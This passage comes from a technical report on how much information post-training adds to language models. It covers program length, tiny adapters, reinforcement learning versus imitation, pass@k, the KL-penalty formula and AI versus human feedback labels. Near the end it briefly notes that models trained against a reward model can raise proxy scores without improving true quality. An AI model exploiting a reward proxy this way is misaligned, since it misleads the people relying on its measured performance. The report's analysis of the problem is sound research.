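
Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. On GSM8K, their best program for SmolLM3 scored 58.4% with the pretrained weights and 82.8% with the post-trained ones. Program length differed much more. Pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), whereas length made little difference for post-trained models beyond about 10⁴ bits. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training lets short programs achieve it.

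But every program length in the study is an upper bound on the true complexity. A short program that works therefore shows that the complexity is low, but a long one doesn't show that it is high, because the researchers may have missed a shorter program.

The 6.2 gigabytes is probably an overestimate. It is roughly the space needed to store all 3 billion of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, but those weights came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the compressed dataset and repeated the training run exactly would produce the same weights and be over a thousand times smaller than the weights themselves. So the figure doesn't show that the pretrained model needs gigabytes of new information, and the drop from pretrained to post-trained is probably smaller than it looks.

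The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained models had already practiced the kinds of question on the tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop, and they ran two further tasks to help separate the effects. Even without this overlap, the 10⁴ bits would exclude whatever the model learned in post-training, because the program's length doesn't include the model's weights. For SmolLM3, post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data.

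### Replies to earlier critics

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the superficial alignment hypothesis because accuracy in math and other skills kept rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that very high scores may require a lot of information, so their definition includes the score. Their program that scores 78.4% with Olmo3-32B is about the size of a photograph, and none of their longer programs did substantially better.

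Both findings can be true, since a model can gain most of its accuracy from a few kilobytes and still improve slowly after that. But the reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Without an agreed limit on what counts as short, people can use the early gains on almost any curve to support the hypothesis and the later gains to dispute it.

Chen and colleagues concluded that math was only partly superficial, because a new output layer recovered only part of alignment's gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what an output layer can express. On Olmo3-7B, they found that Chen's method gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. The programs are long because an output layer contains so many numbers. Llama 2 7B's, for example, has 131 million, which would take about 2.1 billion bits to store at 16 bits each.

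Chen and colleagues asked where in the network a change has to happen, while program length measures how much information it takes to specify the change. A prompt of a few hundred bits can alter how every layer processes a math problem, and a long list of forbidden topics might take many bits to write down but need only a shallow change.

### Thirteen parameters

The programs above learned from example answers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning and found that much smaller changes could work. Ordinary adapters train millions of numbers in a model of this size. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each grid of weights W as follows:

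new W = W + v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + … + vᵤDᵤ

Each D is a fixed pattern of changes, built from W's largest components and some random numbers. Training adjusts only the multipliers v, which every layer can share, so changing one multiplier can alter a large part of the network at once. Thirteen multipliers of 16 bits each fit in 26 bytes.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own GSM8K answers, which a program checked, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 multipliers, and to 95% by adjusting 120. Training on example solutions instead gave only 83% with 13 multipliers and 84% with 120.

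Morris and colleagues think that example solutions contain a lot of incidental wording, and that training pushes the model to store all of it because nothing marks the parts that matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, but that bit is about what matters, whether the answer is correct. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's library of post-training tools, also says that reinforcement learning with this kind of reward provides roughly one bit of information per episode.

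Tan, Du and Feng tested the idea more directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). They trained the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems, either with example answers or by reinforcement learning, and both versions reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more. The version trained on examples stored about 193 bits specific to its training problems, compared with 57 for the version trained by reinforcement learning. When they added secret two-digit codes to another task's training data, training on examples stored 92% of the codes' information. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so rarely earned a reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore need less storage partly because it can teach the model less.

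Tan and colleagues also found that adapters hold only about 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number. If this applies to the adapters that Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted at 16 bits per number, those programs contain perhaps only an eighth to a fifth as many bits of information as their measured lengths.

The 13-parameter result has some caveats. In a larger comparison in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, a gain of under 4 points instead of 15. The improvement is clearer across six math tests, where the average rises from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Both baselines come from another group's evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also already gone through post-training, so the 26 bytes (208 bits) show how little it takes to improve a finished model. That figure doesn't include the code that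 applies the adapter, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' adapter script alone takes 8,376 bits.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten models, including several that had only been pretrained. With four multipliers, reinforcement learning raised pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by 6.9 points. With 256 multipliers, the score rose by 16.9 points, over half of the 28.5-point gain from an ordinary adapter with 81 million numbers. But Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four multipliers.

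Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Wu et al. (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that many surprising results in reinforcement learning appear only when a model already suits the task. These findings fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the smallest changes work where pretraining has already given the model most of the ability it needs. They also mean that a few bytes are enough only for some pairs of model and task.

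### A short program can be expensive to find

A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, but a thief who can only test guesses needs about 5,000 tries on average. Program length measures only the information in the PIN, not the number of guesses needed to find it.

The same goes for the 13 multipliers. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time. They used 90,000 graded answers to find 208 bits, not counting the runs they used to choose a learning rate. If each grade carried a full bit, the feedback would contain over 400 times as much information as the finished adapter. Most of that information was presumably repetitive or concerned problems whose outcome the model could have predicted.

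Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately used this gap. They first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, with 102,400 graded answers. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the resulting model and rounded each of its 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The final adapters ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 for database queries, and kept 84–97% of the larger adapters' accuracy. The exploration happened while training the large adapter, whose size doesn't count toward the length of the small one.

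*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. An adapter with under 0.5% of a model's parameters, trained on 100 problems, matched the math accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The adapter learned by copying that model's predictions, so the reinforcement learning had to come first.

A better search method can also find an equally small adapter with far fewer graded answers. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, which tries multiplier values, fits a statistical model to their scores and uses it to choose which to try next. Across four model families, with one to four multipliers, this matched reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, compared with 101,000 in a typical reinforcement learning run. Part of the advantage came from optimizing the exact accuracy measured in the final test,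 which reinforcement learning can't do directly.

| Adaptation | Size of the result | Graded answers in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GSM8K | 13 numbers (208 bits) | 90,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues, math | 7,726 bits | 102,400 for the larger adapter |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 1–4 numbers | about 101,000 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, Bayesian optimization | 1–4 numbers | about 2,000 to match it |

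The instruction-following programs also have a hidden dependence on earlier training. To make training data for IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had Olmo3 32B Thinking write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts. Removing wrong and duplicate answers left 37,000 examples. Olmo3 32B Thinking had already been trained on those prompts with reinforcement learning, so the programs for pretrained models learned from answers that earlier feedback had helped to produce.

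Length is still informative, even when the search was long. An adapter of C bits is one of at most 2^C possible adapters, which limits how well any of them could fit the training problems by luck. Ignoring smaller terms, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for m training problems is, with high probability,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C × ln 2 / 2m)

For their math adapter, C is 7,726 and m is 456,285, so the last term is about 7.7 percentage points. The guarantee covers new problems from the same source, so a short program is good evidence that a model has learned something general. It is poor evidence that the model needed little feedback, because the guarantee holds however the researchers found the adapter.

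### Tasks that a computer can grade

In all these experiments, a computer could grade the outputs. GSM8K has an answer key, BLEU compares a translation with reference versions, and IFEval checks rules such as "use only lowercase". Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose IFEval because it is simpler and more reliable than human ratings, which are expensive, or ratings from another model. With an answer key, a developer can grade 100,000 attempts without paying anyone to read them.

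None of the tests measures which answer people prefer. IFEval comes closest to ordinary requests, but it checks rules such as avoiding commas or using only lowercase letters, and an explanation of the moon landing could follow both rules without helping a six-year-old understand it. Task complexity could cover preferences, because the scoring rule can be anything, including a rater's choice. The shortest program would then have to contain any information about the raters' preferences that the model can't already work out. It might be as short as the math programs, but finding it would take human judgments, and we can't estimate how many from the math results.

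## Can feedback produce behavior the pretrained model would almost never show?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. Suppose a pretrained model is explaining things to a child and ends one explanation in a thousand with a question for the child. Such questions will turn up during training, and rewarding them can make them common. If the model asks one only once in a trillion explanations, it will almost certainly never do so during training, and there will be nothing to reward. The two cases are surprisingly similar in the formula behind RLHF, so most of the difference between them comes from sampling.

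### What the KL penalty permits

The reweighting formula follows from the RLHF objective introduced earlier. For a single request, with p(y) for the new probabilities and β in place of τ, that objective is

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p_old(y))

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this has an exact solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the algebra line by line. The first step is to take β outside and combine the two sums:

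J = β Σ p(y) log(p_old(y) e^(r(y)/β) / p(y))

The terms p_old(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p\*, and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(p, p\*)

Training can't change the first term. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when p and p\* are the same. The best possible model is therefore

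p\*(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The formula can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but this rarely matters, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some chance, however tiny. To see how much reward it takes to make a rare behavior common, suppose that every answer showing the behavior scores Δ higher than every answer that doesn't. Then

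new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

A behavior with a probability of 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999. A probability of 0.5 is even odds, so reaching it requires e^(Δ/β) = 999, or Δ ≈ 6.9β. For a behavior that starts at 10⁻¹², the same calculation gives Δ ≈ 27.6β. The second behavior is a billion times rarer but needs only four times the reward advantage.

Raters' preferences could easily produce an advantage of this size. If β is 0.1, the one-in-a-trillion behavior needs an advantage of 2.76, which under the Bradley-Terry model means raters choose it 94% of the time. The one-in-a-thousand behavior needs an advantage of 0.69, which means they choose it two-thirds of the time.

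With β at zero, even this limit disappears. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then doesn't include the pretrained model. The ideal model under that objective would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divide it among several if they tied.

### Sampling is the tighter limit

A simpler way to use a reward is to leave the model unchanged, sample n answers and keep the one that scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence between this best-of-n procedure and the original model is at most

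log n − (n − 1)/n

The true divergence can be much lower than this expression gives, although earlier papers treated the expression as exact. For n = 16, it gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 in natural-log units, or about 2.6 bits. But if a model has only two possible answers and gives them equally often, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many samples one draws.

Their analysis also implies that best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Best-of-16 could raise the one-in-a-thousand behavior to 1.6% at most. Reaching 50% takes many more samples:

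| Starting probability | Reward advantage needed for 50% | Samples needed for 50% with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9β | 693 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8β | 693,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6β | 693 billion |

The reward advantage needed grows with the logarithm of a behavior's rarity, while the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the rarity. Reinforcement learning also has to sample, because it learns what to reinforce from the model's own answers. A run that grades 100,000 answers has about one chance in ten million of producing the rarest behavior in the table even once. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one of the rewards it studies produces no learning when the model's initial chance of reaching the reference answer is almost zero.

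Preference comparisons have a version of the same problem. If raters only see answers the model wrote, they can't compare behaviors that don't appear in those answers. The reward model may still score such a behavior, but that score is a guess based on other answers.

### How training gets beyond its first samples

These figures assume that the model's chance of showing the behavior stays the same while it samples. In a real run, the model changes slightly after every batch.

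Suppose a good explanation for a child requires four unusual choices, and the pretrained model makes each one independently one time in a thousand. All four occur together once in a trillion answers. If each choice earns some reward by itself, training can reinforce them one at a time. Once each has reached 50%, one answer in 16 contains all four. But if only the complete combination earns a reward, the model will almost never produce an answer that training can reinforce.

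Developers can also train in rounds, using the model from each round as the reference for the next round's penalty. If they keep the same reward and train to the optimum every time, each round multiplies an answer's weight by e^(r/β). When one answer's reward is 6.9β higher than another's, four rounds multiply its odds against the other by about a trillion.

The formula also treats every answer separately, which a neural network can't do because it uses the same weights to produce all its answers. Rewarding one answer therefore changes the probability of others, including some that never appeared in training. InstructGPT, for example, followed instructions in languages that its mostly English feedback barely covered.

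Tools give a model another way to produce behavior it would almost never show on its own. A search engine can add text to the conversation that the model would never have written, and the right next step may then become likely. For example, a model that would almost never guess the director of an obscure film can look up the name and then search for the director's nationality.

### Why a reward model helps without adding information

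In practice, training a language model with a reward model usually works better than training it directly on the raters' comparisons, as a popular method called direct preference optimization (DPO) does. This is surprising because the reward model learns from those comparisons, so it can't contain more information about the raters' standards than the comparisons do. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, the principle that processing data can lose information but can't create it. The answers that the language model writes during training don't contain any new human judgments either.

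Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) made this more puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by proving that both routes lead to the same model under idealized conditions. The proof assumes that optimization is exact and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. The researchers then compared the routes on a summarization task with Pythia models, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimizer for both. The direct route trained on the comparisons themselves. In the other route, a reward model ranked 25 fresh summaries of each text, and the language model trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model route had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data.

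The researchers tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of texts in the second stage barely helped, so extra practice alone did not explain it. The advantage also didn't depend on a varied set of comparisons, because another round with the reward model still helped when all the summaries came from a single model.

The remaining explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while producing a route from anywhere in the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every square. A reward model may therefore learn a simple standard from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that meet it.

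This predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests support this. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which made them easy to write, and the reward model improved the win rate by only about one point. In the other, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know every reference summary, and anyone who knew them could copy them. The reward model brought no improvement in that test.

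Both tests used automatic labels instead of human ones, and all the experiments involved summarization with one family of models. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If this explanation is right, a reward model helps training use more of the roughly 20,000 bits in the earlier worked example, without adding to them.

### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

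Researchers have argued most about selection in math and programming, where they can count how many problems a model can solve. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing a large number of attempts, k, therefore distinguishes problems the model rarely solves from those it practically never solves. If training only selects among existing behaviors, the trained model should do better than the pretrained model at k = 1 and lose that advantage as k grows.

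Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
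|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy but hardly changed the number of problems the model could solve at all. Later steps added little to single-attempt accuracy and reduced the number of problems the model could solve.

In two comparisons, the trained models also solved almost no problems that the starting models had missed. On the 30 problems of a 2024 math competition (AIME), the pretrained model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

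With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 grade-school math problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, at least one of its correct answers came from valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

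The experiment in the table used no KL penalty, so the reweighting formula placed no limit on how far the model could move from the pretrained one. Even so, the trained model could solve fewer problems than the pretrained model when both were given many attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that most outputs unlike the pretrained model's usual ones are nonsense and receive no reward, which pushes training back toward familiar solutions. Adding a small KL penalty left the success rate on one attempt about the same but sharply lowered it for 128 attempts.

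### How rare the reinforced answers were

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, to every stage of training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as step breaks and the marks around formulas. Without any reinforcement learning, adding these features raised the model's accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% under strict grading, which required the right answer in the right format. Reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5%. Under grading that ignored format, accuracy changed much less.

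They also examined 29 grade-school math problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got right only after training. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model before training solved all 29 at least once. But its average success rate was already 23.5% with a single attempt and 91% with 16. These results are good evidence for selection, but little evidence about behavior a model would almost never show.

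Longer training had a larger effect. When Du and colleagues continued one run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have leveled off, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The 29-problem test used a different model, so it doesn't show whether the untrained model could also have solved the additional problems.

Selection also does more than make a model's most likely answers more frequent. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base with a sampling method that sharpens the model's own probabilities without any reward. This brought no consistent gain on hard competition problems, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy on 120 such problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. A reward indicates which answers are correct, which sharpening can't do.

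Zhang and colleagues then let the untrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the untrained model still added some variety that training had removed.

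Changing a small share of the tokens can still produce a very improbable text. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 substitutions. If the untrained model gave each substituted token a 30% chance, it would make all 250 of those choices about once in 10¹³⁰ attempts. But many other texts reach the same correct answer. So whether the model would "almost never show" a behavior depends on whether the behavior means writing an exact text or solving a problem, and pass@k measures only whether problems are solved.

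### Evidence that training can expand what a model can do

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that the answer is different when models use tools. They extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), where T is the number of times an agent may use a tool in each attempt. Some questions require two searches in sequence, because the second depends on what the first finds. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't answer them that way, however many attempts it gets.

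The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 search questions, and trained another copy to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each model had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each model solved at least once.

| Type of question | Before training | After reinforcement learning | Gained / lost by reinforcement learning | After imitation |
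|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent to solve new problems, but the numbers are small. The training included no math, yet three math problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, which suggests that a few problems will change by chance. If each of six changed problems were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The two kinds of search question together had 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time under the same assumption. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the agent toward search strategies it already used, and improved what it did with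 the results. So a model can solve problems it had failed 64 times by getting better at reusing old strategies.

*KARL* (2026), a study from the AI company Databricks, found larger gains with a stronger starting model, GLM 4.5 Air. One version learned to search biomedical papers and write reports, which earned points for the key facts they covered. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports scored higher than the best of 16 from the original model. Another version learned to find answers that satisfied several conditions at once. The developers left the questions the original model had failed in all 16 attempts out of the training data, yet 37.2% of them became at least partly solvable. None of the questions the original model had always solved became unsolvable.

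Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter, because Yue and colleagues' pretrained models often needed tens or hundreds to match the trained ones. Chance also accounts for some of the 37.2%. A model that solves a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and without any training it would have a 28% chance of solving the question in another 16. Still, the improvement at every number of attempts is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

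*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that some of the lost variety comes from what standard training maximizes. It maximizes the average chance of success, so raising one problem from 1% to 2% counts no more than raising another from 50% to 51%. The paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximize the logarithm of that chance, p, instead. The direction in which this pushes the model (its gradient, ∇) is a sum over pass@k:

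∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps roughly as many terms as there are attempts at each problem, and the only change to the program is dividing by each problem's average reward. With 16 attempts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about seven times the weight of one it solves half the time.

The researchers trained two pretrained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 math problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight cases, the model trained with MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the pretrained model and a copy trained with GRPO. The GRPO copy again did relatively worse at large k. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to shrink the range of problems a model can solve. But with MaxRL, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

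Most of these experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of training, so they can't rule out larger gains from longer runs. They do show that the result depends on the task and the training objective.

### What carries over to human feedback

Most of the rewards in these experiments come from automatic checkers, such as answer keys and unit tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these checkers with learned reward models, whose scores remain proxies for what people want.

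The reweighting formula applies to both kinds of reward because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. In both cases, the model also has to sample a behavior before training can reinforce it. Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments are the most direct evidence here about human comparisons. They examined how well training uses the labels, but not whether the trained model could write summaries it would almost never have written before.

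Pass@k is hard to apply to human preferences. There is no answer key for explanations of the moon landing, and few people would read 256 of them to see whether one is excellent. A reward model could choose among them, but the more candidates there are, the more likely it is to choose one it overrates. Training in small steps carries a similar risk, because the model's answers can end up far from the ones that raters compared. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an earlier finding that, at the same distance from the starting model, an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's scores but did not improve true quality.

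Example answers avoid the sampling problem, because a person can write something the model never would. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k well above the pretrained model's at every k they tested. Human examples could do the same where the writer knows something the model doesn't. But in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, imitating expert solutions reduced the number of sequential search questions the agent could solve from 77 to 73. Developers who rely on comparisons can prompt the model for the rare behavior so that raters can prefer it, or reward the intermediate steps that lead to it.

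## Can labels from another AI replace human labels?

As of 2026, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while Lambert puts the price of the same judgment from a strong AI model at less than a cent. Developers therefore often use a language model instead of human raters. If this works as well as human feedback, the result is hard to interpret. It may mean the raters were adding very little, but the AI has usually learned something about judging from people.

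### How AI feedback works

Researchers call the model that supplies the labels a judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave their judge a prompt containing rating instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the request and two candidate answers, such as the two explanations of the moon landing from earlier. They took the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. A result of 0.6 and 0.4 gives more detail than a person's choice of one answer.

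An AI judge's choice can depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order, the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's model family at the time, chose the same position in 18% of cases, and so switched to the other answer. The smallest version did this in 56% of cases. To reduce the problem, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

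Developers can train a reward model on these labels, just as they would on human ones. They can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each new answer during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible scores by their probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

In the direct method, the judge evaluates the model's current answers, which is an advantage over a reward model trained only on answers collected at the start.

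### The first comparisons with human feedback

AI feedback began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model revised its own answers to fit a written list of principles, and an AI then labeled which of two answers was less harmful. People still labeled helpfulness. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model learned from both kinds of label together. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic's work therefore didn't test whether AI feedback could replace human feedback.

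Lee and colleagues ran that test on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They had PaLM 2 L, the largest version of PaLM 2, label pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of a small model, PaLM 2 XS. Human evaluators compared the trained copies' answers with each other and with those of the supervised baseline, the small model before reinforcement learning.

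| How often evaluators preferred | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback to the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback to the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before the adjustment for length, no difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of replies from the model trained with AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so this measure doesn't show which model was the better assistant.

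The judge didn't have to be larger than the model it trained. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge for summaries, evaluators preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered this to 59%, the same adjusted rate as with the large judge. This is surprising because the small judge agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one.

For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used exactly the same weights for both the judge and the starting model. They used the judge's scores directly as the reward. Evaluators preferred the trained model to its starting point 66% of the time. The judge had no information that the starting model lacked, apart from what was in the prompt, so the training must have drawn out something the model already contained. That fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging an answer can be easier than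 writing one.

### Simulated crowd workers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated human raters to make testing training methods cheaper. They built 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person.

The simulated annotators also favored similar styles to people. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. People preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated annotators. An AI judge can therefore reproduce a human preference for length even when the extra length adds nothing useful.

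But people were much less consistent. An individual's choice differed from the majority vote 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt. To imitate this inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues mixed different annotators and reversed a quarter of the labels at random.

They also compared the two sources of labels directly, starting from the same version of LLaMA 7B and training it on human labels, on labels from GPT-4 alone, or on labels from the noisy simulated group. People then compared each model's answers with DaVinci003's. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the time, and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. The model trained on the noisy group's labels won 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%.

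Human labels did better here even though they were far less consistent than GPT-4's. The five-point lead is only about two standard errors, but there is a plausible reason for it. Dubois and colleagues used the same small pool of crowd workers to label the training data and to evaluate the finished models, so the reward model could learn the tastes of the people who would later score the models. Lee and colleagues used labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected for earlier projects, and their evaluators were probably not the people who gave those labels. Human labels may help more when the goal is to please the people who gave them.

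The human labels in AlpacaFarm weren't completely independent of AI either, because the researchers dropped one crowd worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

### Where human labels still won in 2025

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the label swap with GPT-4o as the labeler. They trained models with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' answers with those of a supervised baseline. On Reddit summaries, human labels gave a win rate of 60.2% and AI labels 59.2%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels gave 55.7%, while AI labels gave 49.2%, no improvement over the baseline.

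The results may differ between the tasks because a short prompt can describe a good summary fairly well, while a good reply in a conversation depends more on what the user wants. Lee and colleagues' judge also matched human labels more often on summaries (78%) than on dialogue (69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness).

That doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues found a tie on helpful dialogue. The two studies used different judges, training methods and scorers, but their human labels may also have differed. After Xu and colleagues replaced a small share of the AI labels with human ones, their reward models predicted the test labels with about 90% accuracy. Lee and colleagues' reward models trained on human labels reached 72–79%, and people often disagree on more than 10% of comparisons. So the labels that Xu and colleagues treated as human were probably much more consistent than ordinary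 ratings, which would make them better training data.

Relabeling the data without people didn't close the gap. Five rounds raised accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labels. People checked a relatively small set of comparisons, and AI judges labeled many more after seeing similar examples from that set. On a benchmark of human preferences, one of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, predicted people's preferences correctly 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o. Another, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 67.6%.

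This isn't a clean comparison of labels, because the reward models also trained on 26 million comparisons. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that their tests of each part of the process confirmed the importance of human annotation. They defined human annotation fairly broadly. Annotators could use search engines and AI models, and had an AI model run code to check whether it worked, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

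Current judges are much stronger than GPT-4o, so some of these gaps may have narrowed. A stronger judge would still need some source of information about what people want.

### What a tie can show

Suppose a judge's labels are as useful as human ones. The judge could have worked out people's standards from ordinary text, in which case the human labels were redundant. But it could also have learned those standards from earlier human labels. The measure of information from the start of the report makes the difference precise. Let L be the judge's label, J the judge and W its written instructions. As before, θ is the raters' standards, x is the request with its two answers, and M is everything the pretrained model contains. The label depends only on the request, the judge and the instructions, apart from random noise, so

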